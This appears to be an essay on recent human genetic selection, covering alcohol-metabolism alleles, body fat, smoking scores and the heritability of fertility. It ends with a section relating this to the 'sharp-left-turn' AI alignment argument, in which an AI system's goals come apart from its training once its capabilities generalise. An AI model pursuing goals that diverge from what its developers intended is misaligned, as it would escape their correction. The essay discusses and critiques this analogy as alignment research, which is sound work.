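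*NOVA1* is one of the 61. Its protein controls how neurons process the RNA copies of many other genes. All but six of the 650,058 human sequences in one database had the modern version. Tajima and colleagues estimated a selection coefficient of 0.082%, but the evidence for selection is only moderate (*p* = 0.019). If that coefficient is the advantage per copy, the modern version would take more than 300,000 years to rise from 1% to 99%. No particular custom is likely to have survived that long, so any cultural cause would have to be something as general as speech or social life.

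The researchers gave mice the human version of the protein to test the effect of the change. Week-old pups with the human version called about as often as other pups when isolated from their mothers, but they made fewer calls with jumps in pitch, and a larger share of those calls were high-pitched. Recordings of these pups attracted mothers no more than recordings of ordinary pups did. Adult males with the human version also called about as often as usual when courting females, but the pitch of their highest calls varied more when those calls contained jumps. The change therefore affects how mice vocalise, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped humans to speak, and it gives no evidence that the change affected what the mice wanted.

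The *ADSL* mice come closer to a test of motivation. Ju and colleagues housed mice with the human protein change alongside ordinary littermates and gradually cut their access to water from 12 hours to 3 hours a night. With 3 hours of access, females with the human change made 1.8 times as many of the first five visits to the water as ordinary females. When only one corner of the cage supplied water, they made 2.8 times as many of the first 20 visits. Males showed no difference.

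The females with the human change were not stronger or faster, and they didn't learn to use the water dispensers more quickly. They were also no more likely to win a standard test of dominance, in which two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends and one has to push the other out. They may have been more motivated to get water when it was scarce, but they might also have been thirstier or better at anticipating when it would become available. The result doesn't fit neatly with self-domestication, since the human version made females more competitive in this one situation. The researchers warn that behaviour in this test doesn't translate directly to people.

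A substance builds up when the enzyme is less active. In people, the team found that alleles associated with higher levels of this substance were also associated with slightly lower intelligence-test scores (genetic correlation −0.13). The changes that spread in modern humans raise the level of this substance, so if selection favoured them for an effect on the brain, that effect may not have been one that raises scores on modern tests.

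### Where the evidence falls short

On the four-part test, the two hypotheses about motives and the two best-studied genes do well on different points:

| Claim | Known variant | Known effect | Evidence of selection | Evidence of a cultural cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm psychology | None | Children differ from other apes, but upbringing may explain much of this | No direct genetic evidence | A plausible mechanism |
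| Self-domestication | Candidates in and around *BAZ1B* | *BAZ1B* affects neural crest cells; effect on human temperament unknown | Lighter skulls and some genetic signs, both disputed | A plausible mechanism with uncertain timing |
| *NOVA1* | Yes | Changes mouse calls | Moderate | None |
| *ADSL* | Yes | Lowers enzyme activity; changes how female mice compete for water | Moderate to good | None |

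The hypotheses about motives propose a cultural mechanism, but they identify no genetic variant with a known effect on the relevant motive. Nobody has linked the genes that do have known variants and measurable effects to a cultural practice. It would be a mistake to connect these genes to the hypotheses unless someone showed that they affect the motives that punishment is supposed to have selected.

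The first two points are also hard to establish. One reviewer, criticising a book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, argues that skeletons and artefacts reveal virtually nothing about ancient minds, and that a plausible benefit doesn't show that a trait evolved for that benefit. The reviewer was discussing a different account of moral evolution, but both objections apply here. Shame, conformity and anger at cheats also might not be separate traits that selection could change one at a time.

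Even if people did become less aggressive, it is doubtful that culture was the cause. Wrangham describes a theory that bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, domesticated themselves because more plentiful food let females stay together and resist aggressive males. This process would not have required socially learned rules. Culture drove human self-domestication only if the process depended on something like a norm or a learned way of planning executions.

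Culture may also have come later than the genetic changes. Richerson and colleagues argue that culture often came first, but concede that this "may not always (or ever) be correct". Large modern brains appeared perhaps 150,000 years before the elaborate tools and art of the Upper Palaeolithic, which began about 50,000 years ago. People may have evolved many of their social capacities for other reasons and only later used them to build complex cultures. Small populations could also explain the delay, because they lose skills more easily and so accumulate them more slowly.

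If either hypothesis is right, though, selection changed human motives by making people more concerned with their group's approval or slower to attack others, and the scans of recent evolution would have missed most of that change. Neither hypothesis predicts a stronger direct wish for children. Without reliable contraception, sexual desire and attachment to children would usually have led people to raise families, so a separate wish for descendants might have added little. A drive to follow norms also doesn't determine which norms people follow, so it could lead one person to raise eight children and another to enter a monastery.

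## Alcohol, tobacco and appetite, where metabolism and motivation meet

Selection can change what people do without changing what they want. Suppose a community learns to brew, and some people drink so much that fewer of their children survive. An allele that made alcohol less enjoyable would reduce the damage by changing a drive. An allele that made drinkers feel ill could reduce it just as well by changing the body's chemistry, and could leave their liking for alcohol's other effects unchanged.

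Alcohol, reliable food and tobacco all appeal to drives that evolved before they were common. Alleles now associated with drinking, body fat and smoking have changed in frequency in the past 10,000 years, apparently through selection. Drinking could well have caused the change in the alleles associated with it, and a new food supply might have caused the change in those associated with body fat. Tobacco can't have caused the change in the alleles associated with smoking, because it arrived too late.

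### How two enzymes discourage drinking

The liver breaks down alcohol in two steps. Alcohol dehydrogenase turns it into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and aldehyde dehydrogenase turns the acetaldehyde into acetate. Edenberg (2007), in *The Genetics of Alcohol Metabolism*, describes common variants that affect each step. One allele of *ADH1B* makes an unusually active version of the first enzyme, so acetaldehyde forms faster. One allele of *ALDH2* makes a version of the second enzyme that hardly works, so the body clears acetaldehyde more slowly. Either allele can cause acetaldehyde to build up when people drink.

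According to *Positive selection acts on regulatory genetic variants in populations of European ancestry*, people with the inactive *ALDH2* allele have severe facial flushing, nausea, headache and a racing heart even after moderate drinking. Disulfiram, a drug for alcohol abuse, causes much the same reaction to alcohol by blocking the ALDH2 enzyme. East Asians with two copies of the inactive allele have a very low risk of alcohol dependence. The fast *ADH1B* allele also lowers the risk of alcoholism.

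Both the drug and the alleles can discourage drinking without making alcohol less rewarding, because they cause unpleasant symptoms when a person drinks. *Elucidating the biological basis for the reinforcing actions of alcohol* attributes the alleles' protection to these symptoms, which acetaldehyde produces, but its main subject is how alcohol and its breakdown products act on the brain's reward system. If acetaldehyde also contributes to the pleasure of drinking, the alleles could have some effect on reward as well.

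*Functional variants in ADH1B and ALDH2 are non-additively associated with all-cause mortality* reports that the fast *ADH1B* allele has a frequency of 73.8% in East Asians and 4.7% in other populations, while the inactive *ALDH2* allele has a frequency of 25.5% in East Asians and 0.03% in other populations. If people inherit their two copies independently, about 93% of East Asians have at least one fast *ADH1B* allele, but only about 6.5% have two inactive *ALDH2* alleles, which give the strongest protection.

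### Whether brewing drove the selection

The evidence of selection on *ADH1B* is much better than for the famous brain genes. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* reports a probability of about one in 100 million that no selection occurred on *ADH1B* in Han Chinese, whereas the same method gave a probability of 13% for *ASPM*. In West Eurasia, Akbari and colleagues estimate a selection coefficient of 2.3% for the same *ADH1B* allele, or about 1.15% per copy. The allele is still rare in Europe, which is consistent with this estimate because an allele with that advantage takes nearly 6,000 years to rise from a frequency of 0.5% to 5%.

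The best-known cultural explanation is rice farming. Peng, Shi and colleagues (2010), in *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations*, studied 2,275 people from 38 populations. The allele was most common in the southeast of China, where rice farming began early, reaching 98.5% in a sample of 32 people from Zhejiang province. In Tibetans it averaged 14.1%. Across 14 regions of China, its frequency correlated at 0.77 with the age of the oldest rice remains. Residues in pottery show that people in China were fermenting rice about 9,000 years ago, so they could have started drinking alcohol soon after they started growing rice.

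However, the 14 regions share much ancestry, and a correlation of 0.77 would not be significant if they provided only as much information as six independent regions. The proposed date of the mutation, 10,000 to 7,000 years ago, is also doubtful. Peng and colleagues obtained an average of about 8,600 years from the DNA on one side of the variant and about 162,000 years from the DNA on the other. They set aside the older figure because DNA on that side is rarely reshuffled between generations, which makes their method unreliable there.

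Gu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Recent Selection on a Class I ADH Locus Distinguishes Southwest Asian Populations*, found evidence that selection also favoured the allele in Southwest Asia. They think the mutation happened only once, in people ancestral to both populations, because the DNA close to it is so similar in the two regions. The DNA farther away differs, so the allele must have become common separately in each region. If so, the mutation is far older than rice farming, and 10,000 to 7,000 years ago could at most be when it began to spread.

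Even that start date may be too early for the strongest selection. Colbran and colleagues found that selection on *ADH1B* in East Asia increased between 100 and 150 generations ago, or roughly 2,800 to 4,200 years ago. *Deep whole-genome sequencing reveals recent selection signatures*, based on 2,234 Japanese genomes, reports selection around both *ADH1B* and *ALDH2* within the past 2,000 to 3,000 years. By then, people had been brewing for thousands of years. The slow initial spread of a rare allele can't explain the delay, because Colbran and colleagues estimated the strength of selection itself. Perhaps people began drinking more heavily or more regularly, or alcohol became more dangerous in combination with something else, as milk may have during famines.

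Ethiopia provides a better test because people there with similar ancestry live in different ways. *Signatures of Convergent Evolution and Natural Selection at the Alcohol Dehydrogenase Gene* (McQuillan, Ranciaro and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,071 people from across Africa. In Ethiopian farmers who speak Semitic and Cushitic languages, the fast *ADH1B* allele had a frequency of 33% and lay on unusually long shared stretches of DNA, as expected after recent selection. These stretches came from West Eurasia within roughly the past 2,000 years. Genetically similar neighbours who hunted or herded did not show these signs of selection.

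This comparison is close to the evidence a cultural explanation needs, since selection seems to have depended on how people lived. But farming changed people's diets as well as their supply of beer. One of the strongest signals in the region was in *MTTP*, a nearby gene that affects how the liver handles fat. *MTTP* scored higher than *ADH1B* (4.17 against 3.24) on a statistic based on long shared stretches of DNA. Selection on a variant suited to a farming diet could therefore have carried the alcohol allele along with it.

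Gu and colleagues doubt that protection from alcoholism was the advantage, and a rough calculation supports them. If one copy of the allele prevented half the harm that alcohol did to reproduction, an advantage of 1.15% would mean that alcohol reduced the number of surviving children among people without the allele by about 2.3%, or one in every 43. That is a large reduction for alcoholism alone, which often does its worst damage after people have had children. Peng and colleagues mention other harms, including fetal alcohol syndrome, which directly affects the next generation. Nobody knows how much ancient people drank or how many fewer children they had as a result.

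### Infection as a rival explanation

The inactive *ALDH2* allele is even harder to explain, because it harms people who never drink. *ALDH2 variance in disease and populations* calls its rapid recent spread "a mystery". Darwin and Stanley (2022), in *The aldehyde hypothesis*, propose that it protected people from tuberculosis. Acetaldehyde is one of the aldehydes, a family of reactive chemicals. Immune cells produce some aldehydes when they fight an infection, and experiments show that aldehydes are toxic to the tuberculosis bacterium, so people who clear them slowly might resist it better. The allele would then have spread despite its harms, like the sickle-cell allele, whose carriers resist malaria.

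Darwin and Stanley cite a study of Korean men that tested for links between the *ALDH2* allele and various diseases. The only significant result was that men with tuberculosis were less likely to carry the allele. But the study's researchers attributed this to drinking, since carriers drink less and alcohol abuse makes tuberculosis worse. Disulfiram reduced the number of tuberculosis bacteria in infected mice about as much as a standard antibiotic did, which fits the hypothesis. But the drug may kill the bacteria directly, by breaking down into a substance that carries copper into them.

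Studying people who never drink would help to decide between the two explanations. Abstainers with the allele should get less tuberculosis than abstainers without it if the body's own aldehydes provide the protection, but not if the benefit comes from drinking less.

*Exploring the genetic diversity of the Japanese population* describes a related hypothesis, that acetaldehyde in the blood protected rice farmers from parasites. This could apply to both genes. But the fast *ADH1B* allele produces extra acetaldehyde from alcohol, so it could protect only people who kept drinking, and selection would then have favoured it in spite of its effect on drinking. The same study found that the *ADH1B* allele became common before the *ALDH2* one, so the two may have had different advantages.

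Drinking is the more plausible explanation for selection on *ADH1B*, because the allele's best-known effect depends on alcohol and its spread is consistent with a link to farming in several regions. For *ALDH2*, infection is a strong alternative explanation. If drinking drove selection on either gene, selection reduced a harmful behaviour by changing how the liver processes alcohol, and left the brain's response to reward largely unchanged.

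### Body fat and appetite

The evidence on body fat comes from polygenic scores, so no single enzyme connects the genes to the behaviour. In the West Eurasian scan, the score for body-fat percentage fell by 1.04 standard deviations over 10,000 years, and the score for waist circumference fell by 0.91. The body-fat score fell by almost as much, 0.97, when every allele was weighted equally, so a few alleles with large effects don't account for the trend. The actual change in fatness would have been smaller, because a score captures only part of the variation between people. If the body-fat score captures a tenth of that variation, the expected fall in body fat is about a third of a standard deviation.

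Akbari and colleagues suggest this could fit the thrifty-gene hypothesis, which the geneticist James Neel proposed in 1962 to explain diabetes. On this view, hunter-gatherers often lacked food, so selection favoured alleles that helped them store fat. When farming made the food supply more reliable, these alleles did more harm than good and became less common.

The main objection is that farming may not have made food more reliable. Skeletons of early European farmers show signs of poor nutrition, and people who often go hungry should benefit from fat as much as hunter-gatherers did. Akbari and colleagues reply that farmers' famines may have been too rare for extra fat to be worth carrying. The length of a famine could also matter, because five kilograms of fat store about 38,500 kilocalories, enough to make up a shortfall of 1,000 a day for five or six weeks, while a failed harvest can leave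 people hungry until the next one.

That reply may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because either frequent or rare famines can fit the evidence. The reply also seems to conflict with the proposal that famine drove selection for milk digestion in the same part of the world. Both could be true if famines were too rare to make storing fat worthwhile but deadly enough to favour people who could digest milk. To find out, researchers would need a record of how often harvests failed and how long the shortages lasted.

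The genetic evidence is also less secure than the size of the change suggests. The score for type 2 diabetes, the disease Neel wanted to explain, fell by 0.43 standard deviations but just missed the scan's threshold. Colbran and colleagues found stabilising selection on diabetes risk instead, both when they tested European effect sizes outside Europe and when they tested East Asian ones outside East Asia. They did find a change in body mass index within Europe, but couldn't exclude differences in ancestry as the cause.

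If selection did reduce body fat, it may have changed how strongly people are motivated to eat. Many genes that influence body weight are active in the brain, where they affect hunger and how soon people feel full. *MC4R*, for example, encodes a receptor in a part of the brain that regulates appetite, and children with a disabling mutation in it are intensely hungry. If alleles that increase hunger became less common, people's desire for food would have weakened slightly, though a geneticist would probably classify the change as metabolic.

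Other alleles affect where the body stores fat and act more in fat tissue. The score for waist-to-hip ratio, which depends heavily on fat storage, also fell, by 0.76 standard deviations, so appetite is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Researchers could split the body-fat score into alleles that act mainly in the brain and those that act mainly elsewhere, then test each part for selection. Until someone does, body fat is only a possible case of selection on a drive. Any such change was modest, since people of European descent still readily overeat when food is cheap.

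### Alleles for smoking before tobacco

The score for being a current smoker fell by 0.68 standard deviations over the same 10,000 years, with strong support in all three polygenic tests. Tobacco came from the Americas and reached Europe only in the sixteenth century, about 17 generations ago. If smoking had caused the whole fall, the score would have had to fall by 0.04 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, that would require people one standard deviation more inclined to smoke to have left nearly 6% fewer surviving children in every generation since. Smoking kills mostly after people have had their children, so an effect this large is very unlikely. The scan also tested for trends that continued through the whole period, and most of that period passed before tobacco reached Europe.

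Selection must therefore have acted on something else that the same alleles affect. Nicotine activates receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that nerves and muscles used long before people smoked, so some of the alleles could have influenced attention or movement. Others may affect impulsiveness or general health. Akbari and colleagues group the result with a fall in the score for overall health decline (−0.83) and a rise in the score for walking pace (+0.87).

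The fall in the smoking score could also be a side effect of whatever raised the household income score by 1.12 standard deviations, since smoking in rich countries is now more common among poorer people. With a genetic correlation of −0.5 between the two, selection on the income-related trait alone would have lowered the smoking score by 0.56 standard deviations, which is most of the observed fall.

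The name of a polygenic score can be badly misleading about what its alleles did in the past, as it is for schooling and may be for body fat. An allele that increases appetite makes people fatter where food is plentiful, but among farmers with little to spare it might have affected how hard they worked for food or how willingly they shared it.

Geneticists can be more confident about what the fast *ADH1B* allele did in the past, because its effect on alcohol is chemical and would have been much the same in the Bronze Age. They can still be wrong about why it was useful, as the debates over infection and fat show.

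### The kind of correction selection made

If the drinking explanation is right, alcohol is an example of selection curbing a desire that had begun to harm people. The change was local. It went furthest in East Asia, and even there the allele's frequency ranges from nearly 100% in one province to about 14% in Tibetans. It was also specific to alcohol, since a person who feels ill after rice wine is no less likely to enjoy opium, gambling or too much sugar.

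Selection may have acted by this indirect route because a more general change would have done too much harm. An allele that dulled all pleasure might also have halved the damage from alcohol, giving its carriers the same 1.15% advantage. But people need to want food, sex and company, and if the allele weakened those wants enough that carriers had over 1.15% fewer children, selection would have removed it. A liver enzyme can make one substance unpleasant without dulling other pleasures, and a suitable variant already existed.

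## Selection on the desire for children since birth control

Birth control let people satisfy sexual desire without having children. In a village without effective contraception, two couples who have sex equally often will probably have similar numbers of children, even if one longs for a large family and the other would happily have none. With reliable contraception, the first couple might raise four children and the second none. An allele that strengthened the wish for children would therefore have little effect on reproduction until reliable contraception became available, and a large effect afterward.

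This is the clearest case of motivational drift, and it can help test whether selection's feedback acts on a motive. The cultural cause is well documented, and researchers have DNA and family-size records for hundreds of thousands of people. The test is limited because the change began only about 140 years, or five generations, ago. Fertility in most of Europe started to fall in the late nineteenth century, decades before the pill, when couples relied on methods such as withdrawal and abstinence. A single allele could hardly spread in that time, but a polygenic trait can change faster.

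### Why fertility became more heritable

Selection can change the desire for children genetically only if genes explain some of the differences in how much people want them. Most of the evidence concerns the number of children people have, and much of it comes from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, genes should account for any extra similarity between identical twins. Doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins gives a rough estimate of heritability. Correlations of 0.40 and 0.25, for example, would give an estimate of 0.30.

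Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, studied Danish twins born from 1870 to 1910 and from 1953 to 1964. They found that genes influenced fertility, but how much depended on sex and on social and economic conditions. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, summarise the Danish estimates for women. Heritability was close to zero before fertility began to fall, reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall, and was still substantial in the later group.

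This pattern would make sense if alleles that affect the wish for children had long existed but made little difference until couples could choose how many to have. *What Explains the Heritability of Completed Fertility?* (Briley, Tropf and Mills, 2016) describes Udry's 1996 prediction that genetic differences would matter more as social norms weakened and people gained control over their fertility. Other traits that affect family size, such as how carefully people use contraception, could then produce the same pattern.

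Another explanation for the low early figure is that selection had already removed most of the useful variation. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* disputes the general version of this idea, that genetic variation in reproductive success should be close to zero. It attributes the idea to a misreading of a theorem by the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who thought that reproductive success was moderately heritable. In 1930 Fisher reported that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each additional child her grandmother had. Since a mother passes on half of her alleles, doubling the first figure gives a heritability of about 0.4. The drop of about half from mother to grandmother also fits genetic inheritance, but a family custom that fades at the same rate would produce the same pattern.

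### The breeder's equation over five generations

Animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

$$R = h^2 S.$$

Here *R* is the response, the change in the trait's average, and *h*² is the trait's heritability. The selection differential *S* is the average for parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for everyone. If cows that give 10 litres more milk than average produce all the calves and the heritability is 0.3, the next generation should give about 3 litres more.

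When the trait is the number of children itself, *S* depends only on how much family size varies:

$$S = \frac{\sigma^2}{\bar{n}},$$

where *σ*² is the variance and *n̄* the average. Suppose one woman has one child and another has three. The average is two, but three of the four children come from the larger family, so the average child's mother has 2.5. The selection differential is therefore 0.5.

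Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by independent random events. Its variance equals its average, so *S* is always one child. The twins studied by Briley and colleagues provide real values. The American sample had an average of 2.09 children with a standard deviation of 1.60, which gives an *S* of about 1.2. The British sample, all women, had an average of 2.05 and a standard deviation of 1.19, which gives about 0.7. Collins and Page put the heritability of fertility in modern populations at 0.2 to 0.4. If these values had applied throughout the past five generations, selection would have had the following effect:

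| Estimate | Heritability | Selection differential | Response per generation | Response over five generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.7 children | 0.14 children | 0.7 children |
| Middle | 0.3 | 1.0 children | 0.30 children | 1.5 children |
| High | 0.4 | 1.2 children | 0.48 children | 2.4 children |

Fertility in Europe fell over this period from roughly four or five children per woman to about one and a half. This fall is compatible with the equation, which predicts only the effect of selection and ignores changes in the environment. But the middle estimate implies that women with the alleles of the 1880s would have almost no children under today's conditions, and the high estimate implies a negative number, so the true response must have been smaller than either.

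One reason is that heritability was probably close to zero at the start. Another is that different alleles can raise fertility in different generations. Collins and Page note that wealthier people used to have more children but now have fewer, at least among women. An allele that helped people become rich could therefore have spread in one century and declined in the next, undoing part of the earlier response. The lowest of the three estimates is the most believable, and even that may be too high.

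### Whether fertility will recover

If selection keeps raising fertility, it could eventually reverse the decline. The United Nations projections that Collins and Page examined assume that once a country's fertility has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3.

In their median projection, the world average at the end of the century is 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 in the original model. Europe's average is 2.46 instead of 1.83. The world population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100, instead of 11.3 billion, and is still growing. According to *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a blog post about the dispute, world fertility in this projection begins to rise again around 2060.

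In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) make two objections. The first is that the groups with the highest fertility are having fewer children too. They examined surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, home to nearly 45% of the world's people, and found falling fertility in all but two. In India it fell in all 16 groups defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but in both groups women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s. If the most fertile group eventually has fewer than about two children per woman, the population will shrink even if that group replaces all the others.

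The second objection is that children don't always follow their parents. Arenberg and colleagues divide women into a high-fertility type and a low-fertility type. Let *F* be the average number of daughters that a high-fertility woman has, and *p* the chance that each daughter is also of the high-fertility type. If the daughters of low-fertility women always take after their mothers, the whole population eventually declines when

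$$pF < 1.$$

If 80% of daughters keep their mothers' high-fertility pattern, the mothers need to average more than 1.25 daughters, or about 2.5 children, to keep the number of women with that pattern from falling.

Their numerical example also lets some daughters of low-fertility women switch to the high-fertility type. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women have 0.33. Daughters of high-fertility women keep their mother's type 80% of the time, and daughters of low-fertility women 75% of the time. Mothers' and daughters' family sizes would then be clearly correlated, and high-fertility women would more than replace themselves, but the population would eventually shrink by about 1.3% per generation.

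The two models treat inheritance differently. In the breeder's equation, the response to selection accumulates, so each generation starts with more of the alleles that raise fertility. In the simplest two-type model, a daughter is equally likely to switch type whether her ancestors had large families for ten generations or her mother was the first to have one. That may describe how people leave a religious community, but it describes genes poorly. Arenberg and colleagues acknowledge that fixed switching probabilities are incompatible with standard genetic models. They also give examples in which the probabilities depend on how common each type is and the population still declines.

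Their argument refutes the claim that inheritance guarantees a recovery, but it doesn't show that selection on fertility is weak. For example, if selection added 0.1 children per generation while cultural change removed 0.3, fertility would keep falling even though people's alleles increasingly favoured larger families. Collins and Page accept that new ways of life could delay the recovery. They describe a 2014 model by Kolk and colleagues in which a low-fertility lifestyle spreads quickly, but people who prefer larger families gradually become more common and fertility recovers. If new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing quickly enough, fertility never recovers.

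Past data are a reason for some caution about the higher projections. Arenberg and colleagues point out that the Collins and Page model implies steadily rising fertility in every country that has completed its fertility decline, which hasn't happened in developed countries over the past half century. They also cite Vogl's survey work, which found that inheritance from parents, whether genetic or cultural, has had only a small effect on overall fertility in the past.

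### Alleles that go with larger families

Researchers can measure selection in living people more directly by testing whether people with higher polygenic scores have more or fewer children. The best-known results concern schooling. In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, Beauchamp (2016) tested seven scores, including those for height, body mass index and schizophrenia, in Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. The clearest result was that people with higher scores for schooling had fewer children. He estimated that this selection lowers average schooling by about a month and a half per generation, far less than social change raised it over the same period. He warned against projecting the figure beyond one generation.

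Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, had a much larger sample, of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. For each standard deviation of the schooling score, women had 0.084 fewer children and men 0.054 fewer. Each parent contributes half of a child's alleles, and the average number of children was 2.84 for women and 2.73 for men. The expected change in the score per generation is therefore

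$$\frac{-0.084}{2 \times 2.84} + \frac{-0.054}{2 \times 2.73} \approx -0.025$$

standard deviations.

The team also checked whether the score had fallen. Among 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990, it fell by 0.018 standard deviations per decade. Part of this apparent fall arose because people with higher scores lived longer, so they were overrepresented among the older people who survived to give a sample. Among those born from 1940 onwards, for whom this bias should be small, the fall was 0.012 per decade. The researchers calculated that differences in family size alone would produce a fall of 0.010 per decade, after allowing for people with high scores having children later. The close agreement makes this some of the best evidence of selection in a modern population. If the scores are comparable, the fall per generation is about 14 times as fast as the long-term rise that Akbari and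 colleagues found.

The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, so Kong and colleagues think the full influence could be declining two to three times as fast as the score. The alleles don't seem to reduce fertility simply by keeping people in education. Among women with equal schooling, a score one standard deviation higher was still associated with 0.071 fewer children, compared with 0.097 fewer before adjusting for schooling. Men with more schooling had slightly more children than other men with the same score, but a higher score was still associated with fewer children.

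One economic explanation for such results, described in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, is that people who can earn more can afford more children but also give up more income when they take time to raise them. Alleles that increase earning power could therefore lower fertility without weakening the wish for children. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024) found mixed support for this theory. Selection was stronger among low-income and unmarried parents, as the theory predicts, but not among less educated or younger ones.

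*Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success* (2023) used data from 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 places in the genome associated with number of children or childlessness. Many are involved in reproductive biology, including puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and menopause, though some are linked to age at first birth, which also depends on people's choices. The study also found continuing selection at the *FADS* genes, so one of the genetic adaptations to diet that began in prehistory may still be under way.

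This study, like the ancient DNA scan, would miss most alleles with small effects, so it doesn't show that selection today acts mainly on the body. Even with everyone in the sample, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an allele only if the allele explains at least about 0.005% of the variation in family size. If the standard deviation is 1.2 children, an allele with a frequency of 50% would have to add about 0.012 children per copy to explain that much. That is an advantage of about 0.6%, which is more than the median for the strongly selected alleles in the ancient DNA scan.

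### Wanting children and having them earlier

Selection can favour larger families without favouring people who want them. In the Icelandic data, the effect of the schooling score on fertility came almost entirely from early births. When Kong and colleagues excluded births to mothers aged 21 or younger, which were 18% of all births, women's scores did not correlate with how many children they had. Women with high scores had fewer children in their twenties but made up for it after 30.

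Births at such young ages are often unplanned. An allele that made people more impulsive, or less careful with contraception, could therefore spread even if its carriers wanted no more children than anyone else. Early births also shorten the time between generations, which gives such an allele an extra advantage in a growing population.

Other evidence of inherited fertility may also reflect timing. Collins and Page cite a study of Danes born in 1968 and 1969. Those with at least four siblings made up 8.8% of the group but had 15.1% of the children born to it by the end of 1994. The oldest were then 26, so people from large families may have been starting earlier rather than having more children over their lifetimes.

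Briley and colleagues examined which traits explain the heritability of family size. They used 2,606 pairs of American and British twins, with data on age at first marriage and first birth, schooling, personality and cognitive ability. Together these traits accounted for all the genetic influence on family size. The timing of first marriage and first birth mattered most, while personality and cognitive ability had a weaker but significant connection.

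The study didn't measure the wish for children directly, so it doesn't show that this wish is unimportant. The way the researchers recorded age at first birth also makes timing look more important. They gave childless people over 50 in the American sample an age of 50, and they used an upper limit of 45 for the British women. Someone who never wanted children therefore counts as having had a first child very late. Even among parents, timing and desire are hard to separate, because a person who badly wants children may start trying sooner.

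For *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility* (2001), Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues asked Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959 how old they were when they first tried to have a child. Genes had a stronger influence on this age than on the number of children. An attempt to conceive is deliberate, so unplanned pregnancies can't explain the result. But the age could reflect when people found a partner or finished their education as well as how much they wanted a child.

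If religious communities encourage large families, alleles that make people more likely to join or stay in those communities could spread. Such alleles might affect the need for company or the tendency to follow norms rather than the wish for children. Arenberg and colleagues report that the share of Americans who are religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, so many people left despite a large difference in family size.

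Collins and Page cite estimates by Rodgers and Doughty that put the heritability of desired, ideal and expected family size in the United States between 0.24 and 0.76. Briley and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Miller and colleagues, which found that some genetic influences affected both how many children people wanted and how many they had. If both findings are right, selection should be strengthening the desire for children somewhat.

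A rough calculation shows how large the change could be. If the wish for children has a correlation of *r* with the number of children, its selection differential in standard deviations is

$$S_{\text{wish}} = r\,\frac{\sigma}{\bar{n}}.$$

The ratio of the standard deviation of family size to its average was 0.77 in the American twins and 0.58 in the British ones. If the correlation *r* is 0.3, the wish for children would strengthen by 0.04 to 0.17 standard deviations per generation across the full range of heritabilities, or by 0.2 to 0.9 over five generations. If selection on the wish became important only with the pill, about two generations ago, the total increase would be about 0.1 to 0.35 standard deviations. These figures could be too high for the same reasons as the fertility estimates, and the correlation of 0.3 is only an assumption.

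Falling birth rates don't rule out a change of this size. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that selection has strongly favoured women who have children early, yet the age at which women in Europe and the United States had their first child rose considerably in the second half of the twentieth century. Culture could similarly hide a stronger desire for children, for example if housing costs or long education led people to have fewer children than they wanted.

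The schooling and family-size studies didn't test for such a change, because none of them used a polygenic score for wanting children. Researchers could build one from a GWAS of how many children childless young adults want. Comparing siblings would help to rule out differences in ancestry and upbringing. There would be good evidence that selection was strengthening the wish for children if people with higher scores went on to have more children, and the score rose from one generation to the next even after researchers accounted for alleles linked to early births, schooling and religion.

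## What the pattern implies for the sharp-left-turn argument

If selection is now strengthening the wish for children, it has begun to narrow the gap between human motives and genetic fitness, which serves as a warning in the sharp-left-turn argument. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the argument its usual form in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some AI system to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, much as humans reached the Moon without having been selected for rocket engineering. He predicts that the system's alignment will prove shallow at the same moment.

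His central analogy is human evolution. Selection for inclusive fitness gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, so they behaved roughly as if they cared about fitness, although they couldn't have understood the idea. When their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they kept eating and having sex to satisfy those desires rather than to increase their fitness, and they invented condoms to avoid conceiving.

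Soares also explains why abilities should generalise better than goals. Systems learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so capable ones tend to end up with similar abilities. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated the analogy in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to the book, places it in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the core claim is that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book, describes the examples of ice cream and peacocks' tails, which would have been hard to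 predict from natural selection. It objects that the argument isn't rooted in evidence.

The analogy has four premises:

1. Human abilities grew much faster than genetic change alone could have produced.
2. Human motives came apart from inclusive fitness.
3. Selection did not repair the gap.
4. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.

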